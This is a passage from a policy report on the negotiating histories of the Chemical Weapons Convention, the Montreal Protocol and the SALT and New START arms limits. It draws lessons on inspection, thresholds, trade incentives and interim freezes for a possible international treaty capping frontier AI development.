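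In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. Despite public horror, the delegations in Geneva still disagreed about inspection three years later.

The Soviet position changed in stages. In 1982 Moscow accepted inspectors at the sites where states would destroy their weapons, and in 1984 it agreed that they could stay there permanently. Under Mikhail Gorbachev the changes came faster. In March 1987 the Soviet Union admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. On 6 August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections on demand that states could not refuse.

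UNIDIR attributes the shift mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union and its allies. American rearmament may also have contributed, though it is hard to tell how much it worried Moscow. The United States had made no chemical weapons since 1969, but it was preparing to produce a new type and began final assembly in December 1987. The American production halt had lasted 18 years without bringing a treaty, but the Soviet Union kept producing until 1987, so we can learn little from this case about the effect of a pause that both rivals observe.

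### Five years of drafting

Once the Soviet Union had accepted inspection on demand, negotiators could stop debating whether to inspect and work out how. By the end of 1987 they had largely agreed how inspectors would watch states destroy their weapons, and they turned to inspection of the civil chemical industry.

The negotiating countries tested the inspection rules before finishing them. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private American chemical plant, and many other countries ran similar trials. Britain carried out six practice inspections at highly secret sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin reported that when hosts refused access, the inspectors usually became more suspicious and demanded to see more. One remedy was to let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings, which protected most of the site without letting the host decide which parts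 to hide. AI companies and governments could hold similar trials in data centres well before agreeing on a treaty.

The superpowers also compared stockpiles. NATO estimates of the Soviet stockpile mostly ran up to 300,000 tonnes, but a few reached 700,000. At the end of 1987 the Soviet Union declared it had no more than 50,000. In September 1989 the two governments agreed to exchange data and then to inspect each other's sites. As the exchange approached, the United States reportedly cut its estimate of the Soviet stockpile to about 50,000 tonnes.

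By then American officials were having doubts about inspection on demand. A review raised concerns that inspectors might see military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and stealth aircraft had only just emerged from years of secret development. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a version that gave the inspected state more protection, which some negotiators saw as a retreat. Lamberth and Scharre make the general point that the openness needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit. A government might likewise demand full access to a rival's AI data centres, then find when the rival agrees that it does not want inspectors in its own.

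The United States had also wanted to keep some chemical weapons for retaliation. Bush, by then president, dropped this demand in May 1991, after the war with Iraq. He also obtained agreement to finish the treaty within a year, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the convention.

Adolf von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the talks, brought them to a close by presenting his own compromise text in June 1992. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), he wrote that "a real sense of urgency" had developed only since the previous year. Several disputes remained:

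- Russia had announced in February that it could not guarantee to destroy its weapons in ten years. Von Wagner's text allowed a slower start and, in exceptional cases, an extension.
- Most delegations had wanted an Executive Council of about 30 members, but so many countries insisted on a fair chance of a seat that it grew to 41.
- Developing countries objected to export controls on chemicals. The main exporting countries promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for members that complied fully. The Indian history considers the concessions on trade probably the key to broad support.

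The conference adopted the text on 3 September 1992, five years and one month after Shevardnadze's speech. Technical drafting alone might have taken less time, since the governments were also arguing about retaliation and military secrets. But the drafters had a structure from 1984 and basic provisions from the superpower talks of the 1970s. AI negotiators would start with published proposals but no text that rival governments had partly agreed on.

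### How the inspection system works

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. The ban therefore covers poisons nobody has yet invented. Inspectors need something more definite to look for, so an annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules.

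| Category | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no peaceful use | Nerve agents, mustard gas | One small plant per country may make up to one tonne a year in total; a few others may make up to 10 kg each |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited civil uses | Thiodiglycol, used in printing inks and in mustard gas | Plants that make, process or use more than a set amount, between 1 kg and 1 tonne, must declare it |
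| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year must declare it, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The schedules determine what inspectors check, but they do not set the limits of the ban. In Scher and colleagues' AI draft, the computing threshold is the main limit. Negotiators of an AI agreement could instead ban systems with certain dangerous abilities and use computing thresholds only to decide where to send inspectors. This would be difficult because developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

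States must make their first declarations within 30 days of joining. Inspectors then check and seal the weapons depots, return regularly until the depots are empty, and stay at the destruction plants while they operate. Industry faces lighter inspection. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, inspectors select plants at random and may visit each at most twice a year. They may make no more than 20 such visits a year in one country, or three plus 5 percent of the declared plant sites if that is lower, so a country with 100 sites would get at most eight.

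Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. The United States and China together could not block an inspection under this rule, but either could block one alone under Scher and colleagues' draft.

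The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. It may then cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms they enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The 36-hour limit was a compromise between delegations that wanted to give the host only a few hours to prepare and others that wanted six days; von Wagner mentions a proposal for six months. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat.

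### What the chemical industry contributed

Inspectors could not check the ban without entering private factories, so negotiators needed the companies' cooperation. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts that early informal contacts included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, arranged by Pugwash, an international movement of scientists.

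The companies took little interest until about 1986, when a treaty began to look possible. In October 1987, two months after Shevardnadze's speech, the main American trade association announced its support. Its members accounted for about 90 percent of American chemical manufacturing. The association asked for protection of trade secrets, opposed expanding the planned checks on civil plants at all, and said that a foolproof system of routine inspection was not feasible.

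Company experts then met negotiators in Geneva and advised them on reporting methods and inspection procedures. In September 1989, at a conference in Canberra, the world's chemical industry jointly endorsed the treaty for the first time. The final text addressed many of the companies' concerns. It has a separate annex on confidentiality, and most plants report their output only in broad ranges. Companies later let inspectors train at their plants.

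Kenyon explains that industry leaders wanted the public to see them as opponents of chemical weapons. They also had a commercial motive. Before the US Senate voted on ratification, the head of the American association warned in a letter, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, that staying out could cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars in exports. In a 2002 speech for the US Commerce Department, Goldman said that the convention would never have entered into force without the industry's support. That support came with conditions, as Goldman also warned against upsetting the balance between inspection and the burden on companies.

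AI companies could similarly use their knowledge of data centres to help design inspections that reveal how chips are being used without exposing customers' data or models' internal details. But chemical companies earned their money from products such as pesticides and plastics, so a ban on nerve gas required almost nothing of them beyond paperwork and inspections. A cap on frontier AI would restrict the main product of the companies advising on it, giving them a strong reason to argue for high thresholds and weak inspection. Governments could partly offset this by copying the convention's commercial incentive, for example by restricting sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

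### From signature to the first inspections

One hundred and thirty states signed the convention in Paris in January 1993. It could enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after signature. The two years were meant to give a preparatory commission time to build the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The commission started work in The Hague in February 1993 and had more than four years to prepare, because ratifications came slowly. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States had ratified only four days earlier, after a long fight in the Senate. Russia did not join until November.

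By then the commission had 175 staff and 148 trainee inspectors, but it had spent three years negotiating with the Dutch authorities over accommodation. Its final report listed 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues, including how dilute a chemical must be to be exempt from declaration. The OPCW could employ only citizens of member states, so senior Russian, Iranian and Pakistani staff had to step down on the day the treaty took effect.

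Inspectors had made their first visits to American weapons sites by the time Russia joined, about six months after the Convention took effect. In 1998 they carried out 261 inspections at 198 sites. The IAEA made its first inspection about five years after its statute took effect, and the first inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty came almost two years after that treaty took effect. The chemical negotiators had written the inspection rules into the treaty and hired inspectors in advance, so most of the delay came before the treaty took effect.

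Inspection of American industry was slower. Congress took a long time to pass the necessary law, and the United States was expected to submit its first industrial declarations only in 2000. Chemical companies elsewhere had been inspected repeatedly while their American competitors had not been inspected at all, and Kenyon reports that this strained their willingness to cooperate. An AI treaty would probably need similar legislation to give inspectors access to private data centres.

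The convention took about 17 and a half years to reach working verification, counting from the working group of March 1980, or about 13 and a half from the 1984 mandate to write a treaty.

### Whether the extra years bought a stronger treaty

The biological and chemical conventions had the same starting point, so their timetables can be compared directly.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
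|---|---|---|
| From the 1968 agenda item to signature | 3 years 8 months | 24 years 5 months |
| From the 1968 agenda item to entry into force | 6 years 7 months | 28 years 8 months |
| Length in print | Under 4 pages | 103 pages, with annexes |
| Who checks that states destroy their weapons | Nobody | OPCW inspectors |
| Worst known violations | A vast secret Soviet weapons programme | Repeated Syrian attacks; Russian use of nerve agents |

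The chemical convention's clearest advantage is that inspectors verify the destruction of weapons. By April 1999 the OPCW had checked declarations of 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and its inspectors had watched states destroy 2,371 tonnes. The work ran far behind schedule. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. But other governments had inspectors to confirm the destruction, whereas they had to rely on the United States' own account when it destroyed its biological weapons in the 1970s.

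Inspection did not prevent serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over a declared stockpile. Bashar al-Assad's government then kept using chemical weapons against its own people. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), a former head of the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit, calls this an existential threat to the convention's integrity and accuses Russia of trying to undermine the OPCW's reports. Since 2018 the OPCW has had a team to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and the team has found the Syrian government responsible.

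Russia's record shows the limits of inspecting what a state declares. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy in England was poisoned with novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Walker blames the Russian state for this attack and for a later one on an opposition leader.

International investigators established within a few years that Syria had used chemical weapons, but the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden until a defector described it. This comparison makes the chemical convention look somewhat more effective than it is, because attacks leave victims and samples, while secret production may leave no public trace. Russia's novichok is a fairer parallel to the Soviet programme, and routine inspection did not find it.

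The two conventions partly support the claim that weaker treaties are faster to negotiate. Leaving out inspection made the biological convention quick to negotiate, and including it made the chemical one stronger. But long talks do not guarantee a strong treaty, as the failed inspection protocol for the biological convention showed. The chemical talks were slow mainly because governments were deadlocked for 19 years before the five years of drafting. If states had paused chemical weapons production in 1968 to allow time for a treaty with inspectors, the pause would have had to last until Soviet politics changed, and no negotiator could have predicted when that would happen.

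### Cold War politics and the value of the weapons

Perhaps the drafters' choice between speed and strength mattered less than the politics of the time. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection in 1971 but did in 1987. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. A count of treaties cannot prove this, but the dates are consistent with it. The chemical convention was finished just after the Cold War, and the United States rejected the biological protocol in 2001.

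The ban may also have taken so long because the weapons were useful. American and British officials had argued that a chemical ban needed stricter checks because chemical weapons had greater military value. UNIDIR is somewhat sceptical of this argument, noting that armed forces were reluctant to give up the weapons. Insisting on inspection may have been partly a respectable way to justify delay.

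By 1989 the United States had less to lose from a ban. That September, Bush offered to destroy more than 80 percent of the American stockpile if the Soviet Union did the same, but Congress had already ordered about that much, mostly older weapons, to be destroyed by 1997. Lamberth and Scharre write that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons but are still legal for the powers that have them because they are so valuable. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially useful.

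Low military value helps explain why governments could ban both chemical and biological weapons, and why they banned biological weapons first. The change in Soviet policy better explains why the chemical ban came in 1992 and not in 1980, since the weapons themselves had changed little.

Both explanations are discouraging for a cap on frontier AI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so major powers are not in a period like the early 1990s. Governments also value advanced AI far more than they valued nerve gas. If value matters as much as Lamberth and Scharre believe, slow, careful negotiation would not be enough to get the United States and China to accept a strong treaty. They would first have to decide that uncontrolled development was a greater danger to them than giving up some of its benefits.

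## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments negotiated it in nine months, after more than three years of talks on a framework convention, signed in Vienna in 1985, that set no limits on these chemicals. By comparison, they took more than two decades to ban chemical weapons. Although the protocol is not an arms control treaty, it is the best-known case of an agreement that began modestly and became strict.

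### From a hypothesis to a framework

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there would keep destroying ozone for decades. The United States and some Nordic countries soon banned CFCs from most spray cans.

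The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) decided in May 1981 to start work on a global convention. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists seven meetings between January 1982 and January 1985. The meetings took about 40 days in total, so most of the three years passed between them.

The group also tried to write a protocol limiting CFCs, but each side favoured measures that suited its own industry. Six countries, including the United States and Canada, offered four options aimed mostly at spray cans, where the Americans had already acted. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity above its current output. The Americans warned that the damage might be irreparable before such a cap had any effect, and the Europeans replied that a ban on spray cans would ignore the uses that were growing. Both objections were sound. Mostafa Tolba,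 the head of UNEP, told the group that since 1976 CFC use in spray cans had fallen 51 percent while other uses had risen 56 percent.

Governments put this dispute aside and adopted the convention on 22 March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" against activities that harmed the ozone layer. In a resolution printed with UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), they also asked for a workshop on the costs and effects of controls, more talks, and a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987".

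The resolution also urged states to control their emissions in the meantime but did not require them to, and emissions were still rising when the protocol talks began. Negotiators could accept this because the danger seemed distant. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the models had predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at their existing level.

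### What the ozone hole changed

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent since the 1960s. In a Georgetown University case study, *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, Goodman and Bogart argue that this "ozone hole" prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and other countries.

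Benedick gives the ozone hole a smaller role. He says most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Strong evidence against CFCs came only after countries had signed the protocol. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and other populated regions, and that CFCs were responsible.

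The ozone hole affected the mood of the talks. UNEP's deputy head mentioned it when he opened them, and the Argentine delegate worried about ozone loss so close to his country. But governments had planned a workshop and a conference for 1987 before the British paper appeared. The discovery probably made them more willing to use a process they had already started, much as the Cuban missile crisis did for the test ban.

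### Nine months of talks

Formal talks on the protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent. The European Community suggested limiting production of the two main CFCs, possibly at 1986 levels, and reviewing the matter later.

When a second session ended in February 1987, European and American delegates were still predicting very different rates of ozone loss. Tolba feared that governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. In April UNEP brought the leading modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, and had them run their models on the same nine scenarios. The results mostly differed by less than each model's own margin of error.

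Later that month the European Community accepted a freeze at 1986 levels and an automatic 20 percent cut. In UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the European delegate credited this shift to a draft text by the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, which suggests that the modelling removed an objection more than it changed minds. After that, delegates argued mainly about which chemicals to include and how far to go beyond 20 percent. Tolba held informal talks in Brussels in June and put his own figures into the next draft. Governments settled the remaining issues in Montreal and signed the protocol on 16 September.

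The framework talks saved time. Delegates began with the fifth revision of a draft protocol, and the convention had already settled how to handle amendments and disputes. Lang had presided over the Vienna conference, so he knew the subject and many of the people. But governments had also had a draft in March 1985 and had failed to agree on it. By April 1987 the largest group of reluctant producers had accepted cuts, and because regular reviews were promised, governments did not have to settle the final goal. Lang told delegates that only a step-by-step approach was feasible.

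The negotiators also avoided the subject of inspection, which had delayed the chemical weapons talks most. The protocol has no inspectors, and each member reports its own production, imports and exports every year. The protocol left the procedure for handling violations to the members' first meeting. Italy's delegate had praised the European proposal as practical because it involved no verification.

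| Event | Date | Time since the framework talks began |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention adopted | 22 March 1985 | 3 years 2 months |
| Protocol talks begin | 1 December 1986 | 4 years 10 months |
| Montreal Protocol signed | 16 September 1987 | 5 years 8 months |
| Protocol enters into force | 1 January 1989 | 6 years 11 months |
| Freeze on CFCs begins | July 1989 | 7 years 5 months |

The original members had to report their first data by April 1989, two years and four months after the protocol talks began. This reporting is the nearest equivalent to working verification, but it is much weaker than inspection.

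### How a modest deal grew

The first version of the protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Governments initially agreed to halve CFC use, and within five years they had agreed to end it.

| Agreement | Limits on the original CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from July 1989; 20 percent cut from July 1993; 50 percent cut from July 1998 |
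| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by the end of 1995 |

The treaty text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), lets members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a decision that binds all of them, without new ratifications. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it represents at least half of the members' total consumption. The London changes to existing limits, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), took effect in just over eight months. Adding new chemicals required a formal amendment and ratification, and the London amendment took more than two years to enter into force.

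The 50 percent cut would happen automatically unless a two-thirds majority of members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. One alternative in the April draft would have required a vote in favour of the second round of cuts, so hesitant governments could have blocked them by doing nothing.

Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using reports from expert panels. These reviews proved very important because the models behind the 1987 limits had underestimated the damage. Smith (2010), a retired American official, says in The Foreign Service Journal that more than 500 scientists and other experts contributed to the work behind the London decisions. In 1992 another assessment found ozone loss spreading over populated areas, and delegates from 56 countries largely agreed to bring the phase-out forward, according to the India Environment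 Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row* (1992). Benedick counts more than 90 controlled chemicals by 2005.

Trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members from their own consumption, so those exports counted against their limits. A non-member could avoid the import ban only by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

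To take effect, the protocol needed eleven ratifications representing at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986, so any group of countries that used more than a third could block it. The United States ratified in April 1988, Japan in September and the Soviet Union in November. The European Community and most of its members followed in the second half of December, just in time for the planned start on 1 January 1989. China and India had not joined, but they used little at the time.

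Poorer countries needed more persuading. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The 1987 text gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person an extra ten years to comply, but promised financial help only in general terms. In 1990 members created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and donors pledged $2.1 billion for 1991 to 2005. Smith considers the fund and the extra time essential to bringing in China and India. The protocol now has 198 parties.

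Using 1986 as the base year probably helped as well. Producers could not earn a higher allowance by raising output during the talks, so they had less reason to rush than the nuclear powers had before the 1958 moratorium. The Soviet Union wanted to use later years, and the final text let countries count some factories already under construction.

### The producers and their substitutes

A popular explanation for the protocol is that American chemical companies, above all DuPont, had replacements ready and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy them. The companies' behaviour partly fits this explanation. *This Day in History* quotes a DuPont spokesman as saying in 1986 that there was no immediate crisis demanding "unilateral regulation". American firms had more to fear from a national law, which would not bind their foreign competitors, than from a treaty that would. In September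 1986, three months before the talks began, an alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls.

European producers resisted for longer. According to Benedick, ICI, Atochem and Hoechst wanted to keep their markets and put off the cost of switching. His delegation came across an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Japan's delegate asked for shared access to information about substitutes so that a few countries could not monopolise it, which suggests that other governments expected the leading firms to profit.

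But the substitutes were not yet on sale in quantity. In April 1987 UNEP's experts listed three promising ones, none of which had been produced anywhere in the world in 1985. CFC-22, a weaker ozone-depleting chemical, was already in wide use, but it was not suitable for every purpose. Benedick says that the 1987 targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and that the race for substitutes started after signature. Four months after signature, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T helped develop a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards.

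Benedick had an incentive to present the treaty he helped negotiate as bold, but the production figures support his account. Companies could see that replacements were possible but did not yet know how much they would cost. The treaty then guaranteed a market for the replacements, and falling costs made each later round of cuts easier to accept.

### What could carry over to AI

Several researchers recommend starting with a framework convention on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Maas and Villalobos to list the planned protocols in the convention, with timetables for negotiating them. The Vienna resolution similarly set a target of 1987 for a protocol. Governments could probably agree on such a convention fairly quickly, since it would not limit anyone's AI development.

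Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to start with the Vienna Convention, which set no limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that AI is moving too fast for this and proposes reversing the order. Limits on computing power would apply from the start, and governments would spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. This would deal with the problem of speed, but the Vienna Convention was easy to sign because it had no limits, and a first stage that included them would be about as hard to negotiate as a full treaty.

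The rule on adjustments is probably the most useful to copy, because new ratifications would take far too long each time an AI agreement had to lower its computing thresholds. Even the Montreal procedure might be too slow. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold would have to more than halve in the eight months that the London adjustments took to become binding. Weighting votes by computing power might also let the United States block any change alone, a problem that weighting them by CFC consumption did not create.

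If the treaty entered into force once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had ratified it, the United States and its allies might meet that threshold without China. The treaty should therefore require ratification by both the United States and China.

Trade limits could work well against smaller states, because few countries can make advanced chips. They would do little against a country that was already cut off from the best chips or made its own. Basing a cap on a year before the talks began could discourage companies from rushing to build data centres before the cap took effect. It would also preserve the leaders' advantage, as one delegate complained in 1986 about a freeze on CFC production.

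*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and cost-sharing arrangements. But in 1987 scientists agreed only on what their models predicted, and had not yet shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer worldwide. AI negotiators might therefore be able to act without proof of catastrophe, but they would need experts from rival countries to reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, as the modellers did at Würzburg.

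Alternatives to frontier AI are harder to find than alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, while a company limited to today's AI models loses whatever a more capable model would have earned. Existing models and specialised systems could be enough for some purposes, such as particular medical or industrial tasks, but they would not satisfy investors or governments that want the most capable system.

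The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also followed a framework convention, on climate change, but its results were poor. Smith blames this partly on late preparation, as the United States appointed its chief negotiator only a couple of months before the final meeting. Better preparation would have helped, but fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs. Starting small also failed for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that the lack of a verification protocol undermined later efforts to strengthen that treaty.

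The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an AI agreement is the military value of cheating. A country that cheated on the Protocol gained some cheap coolant, which hardly threatened its neighbours, so governments could accept each other's figures without sending inspectors. Secretly training a more capable AI model might give a country an advantage in war or espionage before anyone noticed. The United States and China would therefore want inspections before they accepted a cap, and the Montreal negotiators never had to agree on inspections.

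## Interim freezes and whether they led to full treaties

Some negotiators have frozen an activity at roughly its existing level under a temporary deal, then worked on the full treaty while the freeze held. Many supporters of an AI pause have this sequence in mind. It differs from the ozone negotiations, which began with general duties and added limits later.

A freeze keeps the problem from growing while diplomats negotiate. It also seems easier to agree on than a treaty, since the parties only have to accept the current situation temporarily. Of five well-known freezes since 1972, two led to agreements that took effect, two led to signed treaties that never entered into force, and one has lasted four decades without a permanent settlement.

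### Why a temporary deal can be quicker

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the main theoretical reason to expect temporary deals to be quicker to negotiate. Governments first have to choose among several possible deals, and then stop each other from cheating. A long-lasting deal discourages cheating, because a government that cheats risks losing years of benefits. But it also makes the bargaining harder, because whoever wins the better terms will enjoy them for years.

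In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. In the simplest case, each state gets a share *x* of the yearly benefits under the deal it prefers and a smaller share *y* under the other, and each pays a yearly cost *c* while they have no deal. Both hold out until one gives way. At any moment, each state gives way at the rate

*r*(*y* + *c*) / (*x* − *y*)

where *r* is the rate at which the states discount future benefits. The discount rate includes the chance that events will end the deal early, so a short-lived deal has a high *r*.

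Suppose *x* is 0.6, *y* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Each state then gives way at a rate of 2.5*r*, and the average wait until one does is 1/(5*r*) years. If *r* is 20 percent a year, which roughly fits a deal that both states expect to last five years, the average wait is one year. If *r* is 5 percent, which fits a deal of about twenty years, the average wait is four years.

However, a short-lived deal is harder to enforce. In the model, states comply only if *r* multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating stays below a certain limit. If both sides expect a deal to last half as long, they need to detect cheating about twice as fast. An interim freeze on AI would therefore need faster detection than a permanent treaty, even though it would start before an inspectorate existed.

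Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the bargaining half of the argument on a random sample of international agreements. Agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. The time limit may not explain the whole difference. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that states use time limits more when the future is uncertain, and they may also use them more on subjects that are easier to settle. The study also compared single negotiations, whereas a freeze followed by a treaty requires two.

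### The SALT freeze of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and soon disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union wanted to include American nuclear forces based near its borders, and later proposed to limit only missile defences. The two governments broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to write a treaty on missile defences and set partial limits on offensive missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed both documents on 26 May 1972, so even the partial freeze on offensive missiles took two and a half years to negotiate.

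The offensive part, the Interim Agreement, was to last five years. Neither side could start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. According to the text reproduced in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the governments relied on satellites and other national means to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. They also agreed to observe the limits from the day of signature, four months before the agreement took effect.

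Both governments promised to keep negotiating. The American delegation warned that without a fuller agreement within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the missile-defence treaty.

Talks on the full treaty, SALT II, began in November 1972. Two years later Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met at Vladivostok and agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. In their joint statement, the *Vladivostok Agreement*, they saw "favourable prospects" of finishing in 1975, but the negotiators needed until 1979. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two main obstacles were how to treat cruise missiles and whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had the range to count towards the ceiling. In March 1977 the new Carter administration proposed deeper cuts, and the Soviet government rejected them as a departure from Vladivostok.

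Some of this trouble came from the terms of the freeze, which left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers. The United States could accept this for a few years because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, but many in Congress did not want those numbers to become permanent. In September 1972 both houses passed a resolution urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. A temporary deal can lower the stakes, as Fearon's model assumes, but it does so less when each side suspects that the temporary numbers will become the starting point for the next treaty.

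The freeze also covered launchers but not warheads. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, notes that by 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union followed, and both arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed fairly steady. New technology gave the negotiators more to argue about each year.

The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, long before SALT II was ready. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep to the limits if the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet government made a similar announcement two days later. These statements kept the freeze going without requiring a treaty or a vote.

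Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate. The treaty never entered into force, and START I superseded it in 1991, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. Both governments still said they would respect it. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced in May 1986 that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions. By then, the two powers had been under loose limits for fourteen years without ratifying a full treaty on offensive weapons.

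### The end of New START in 2026

The United States and Russia had a chance to repeat the parallel statements of 1977 when New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the numerical limits, and the United States promised the same, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*. Without inspections, the United States could no longer be sure that Russia was keeping its promise. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an official American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

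In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that the two sides discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi as the treaty ran out. Trump announced that he wanted a new and better treaty instead. American officials wanted future talks to include Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, and China's growing arsenal.

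On 11 February Russia unilaterally declared a conditional freeze. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said he knew of no agreement to do so, according to RFE/RL.

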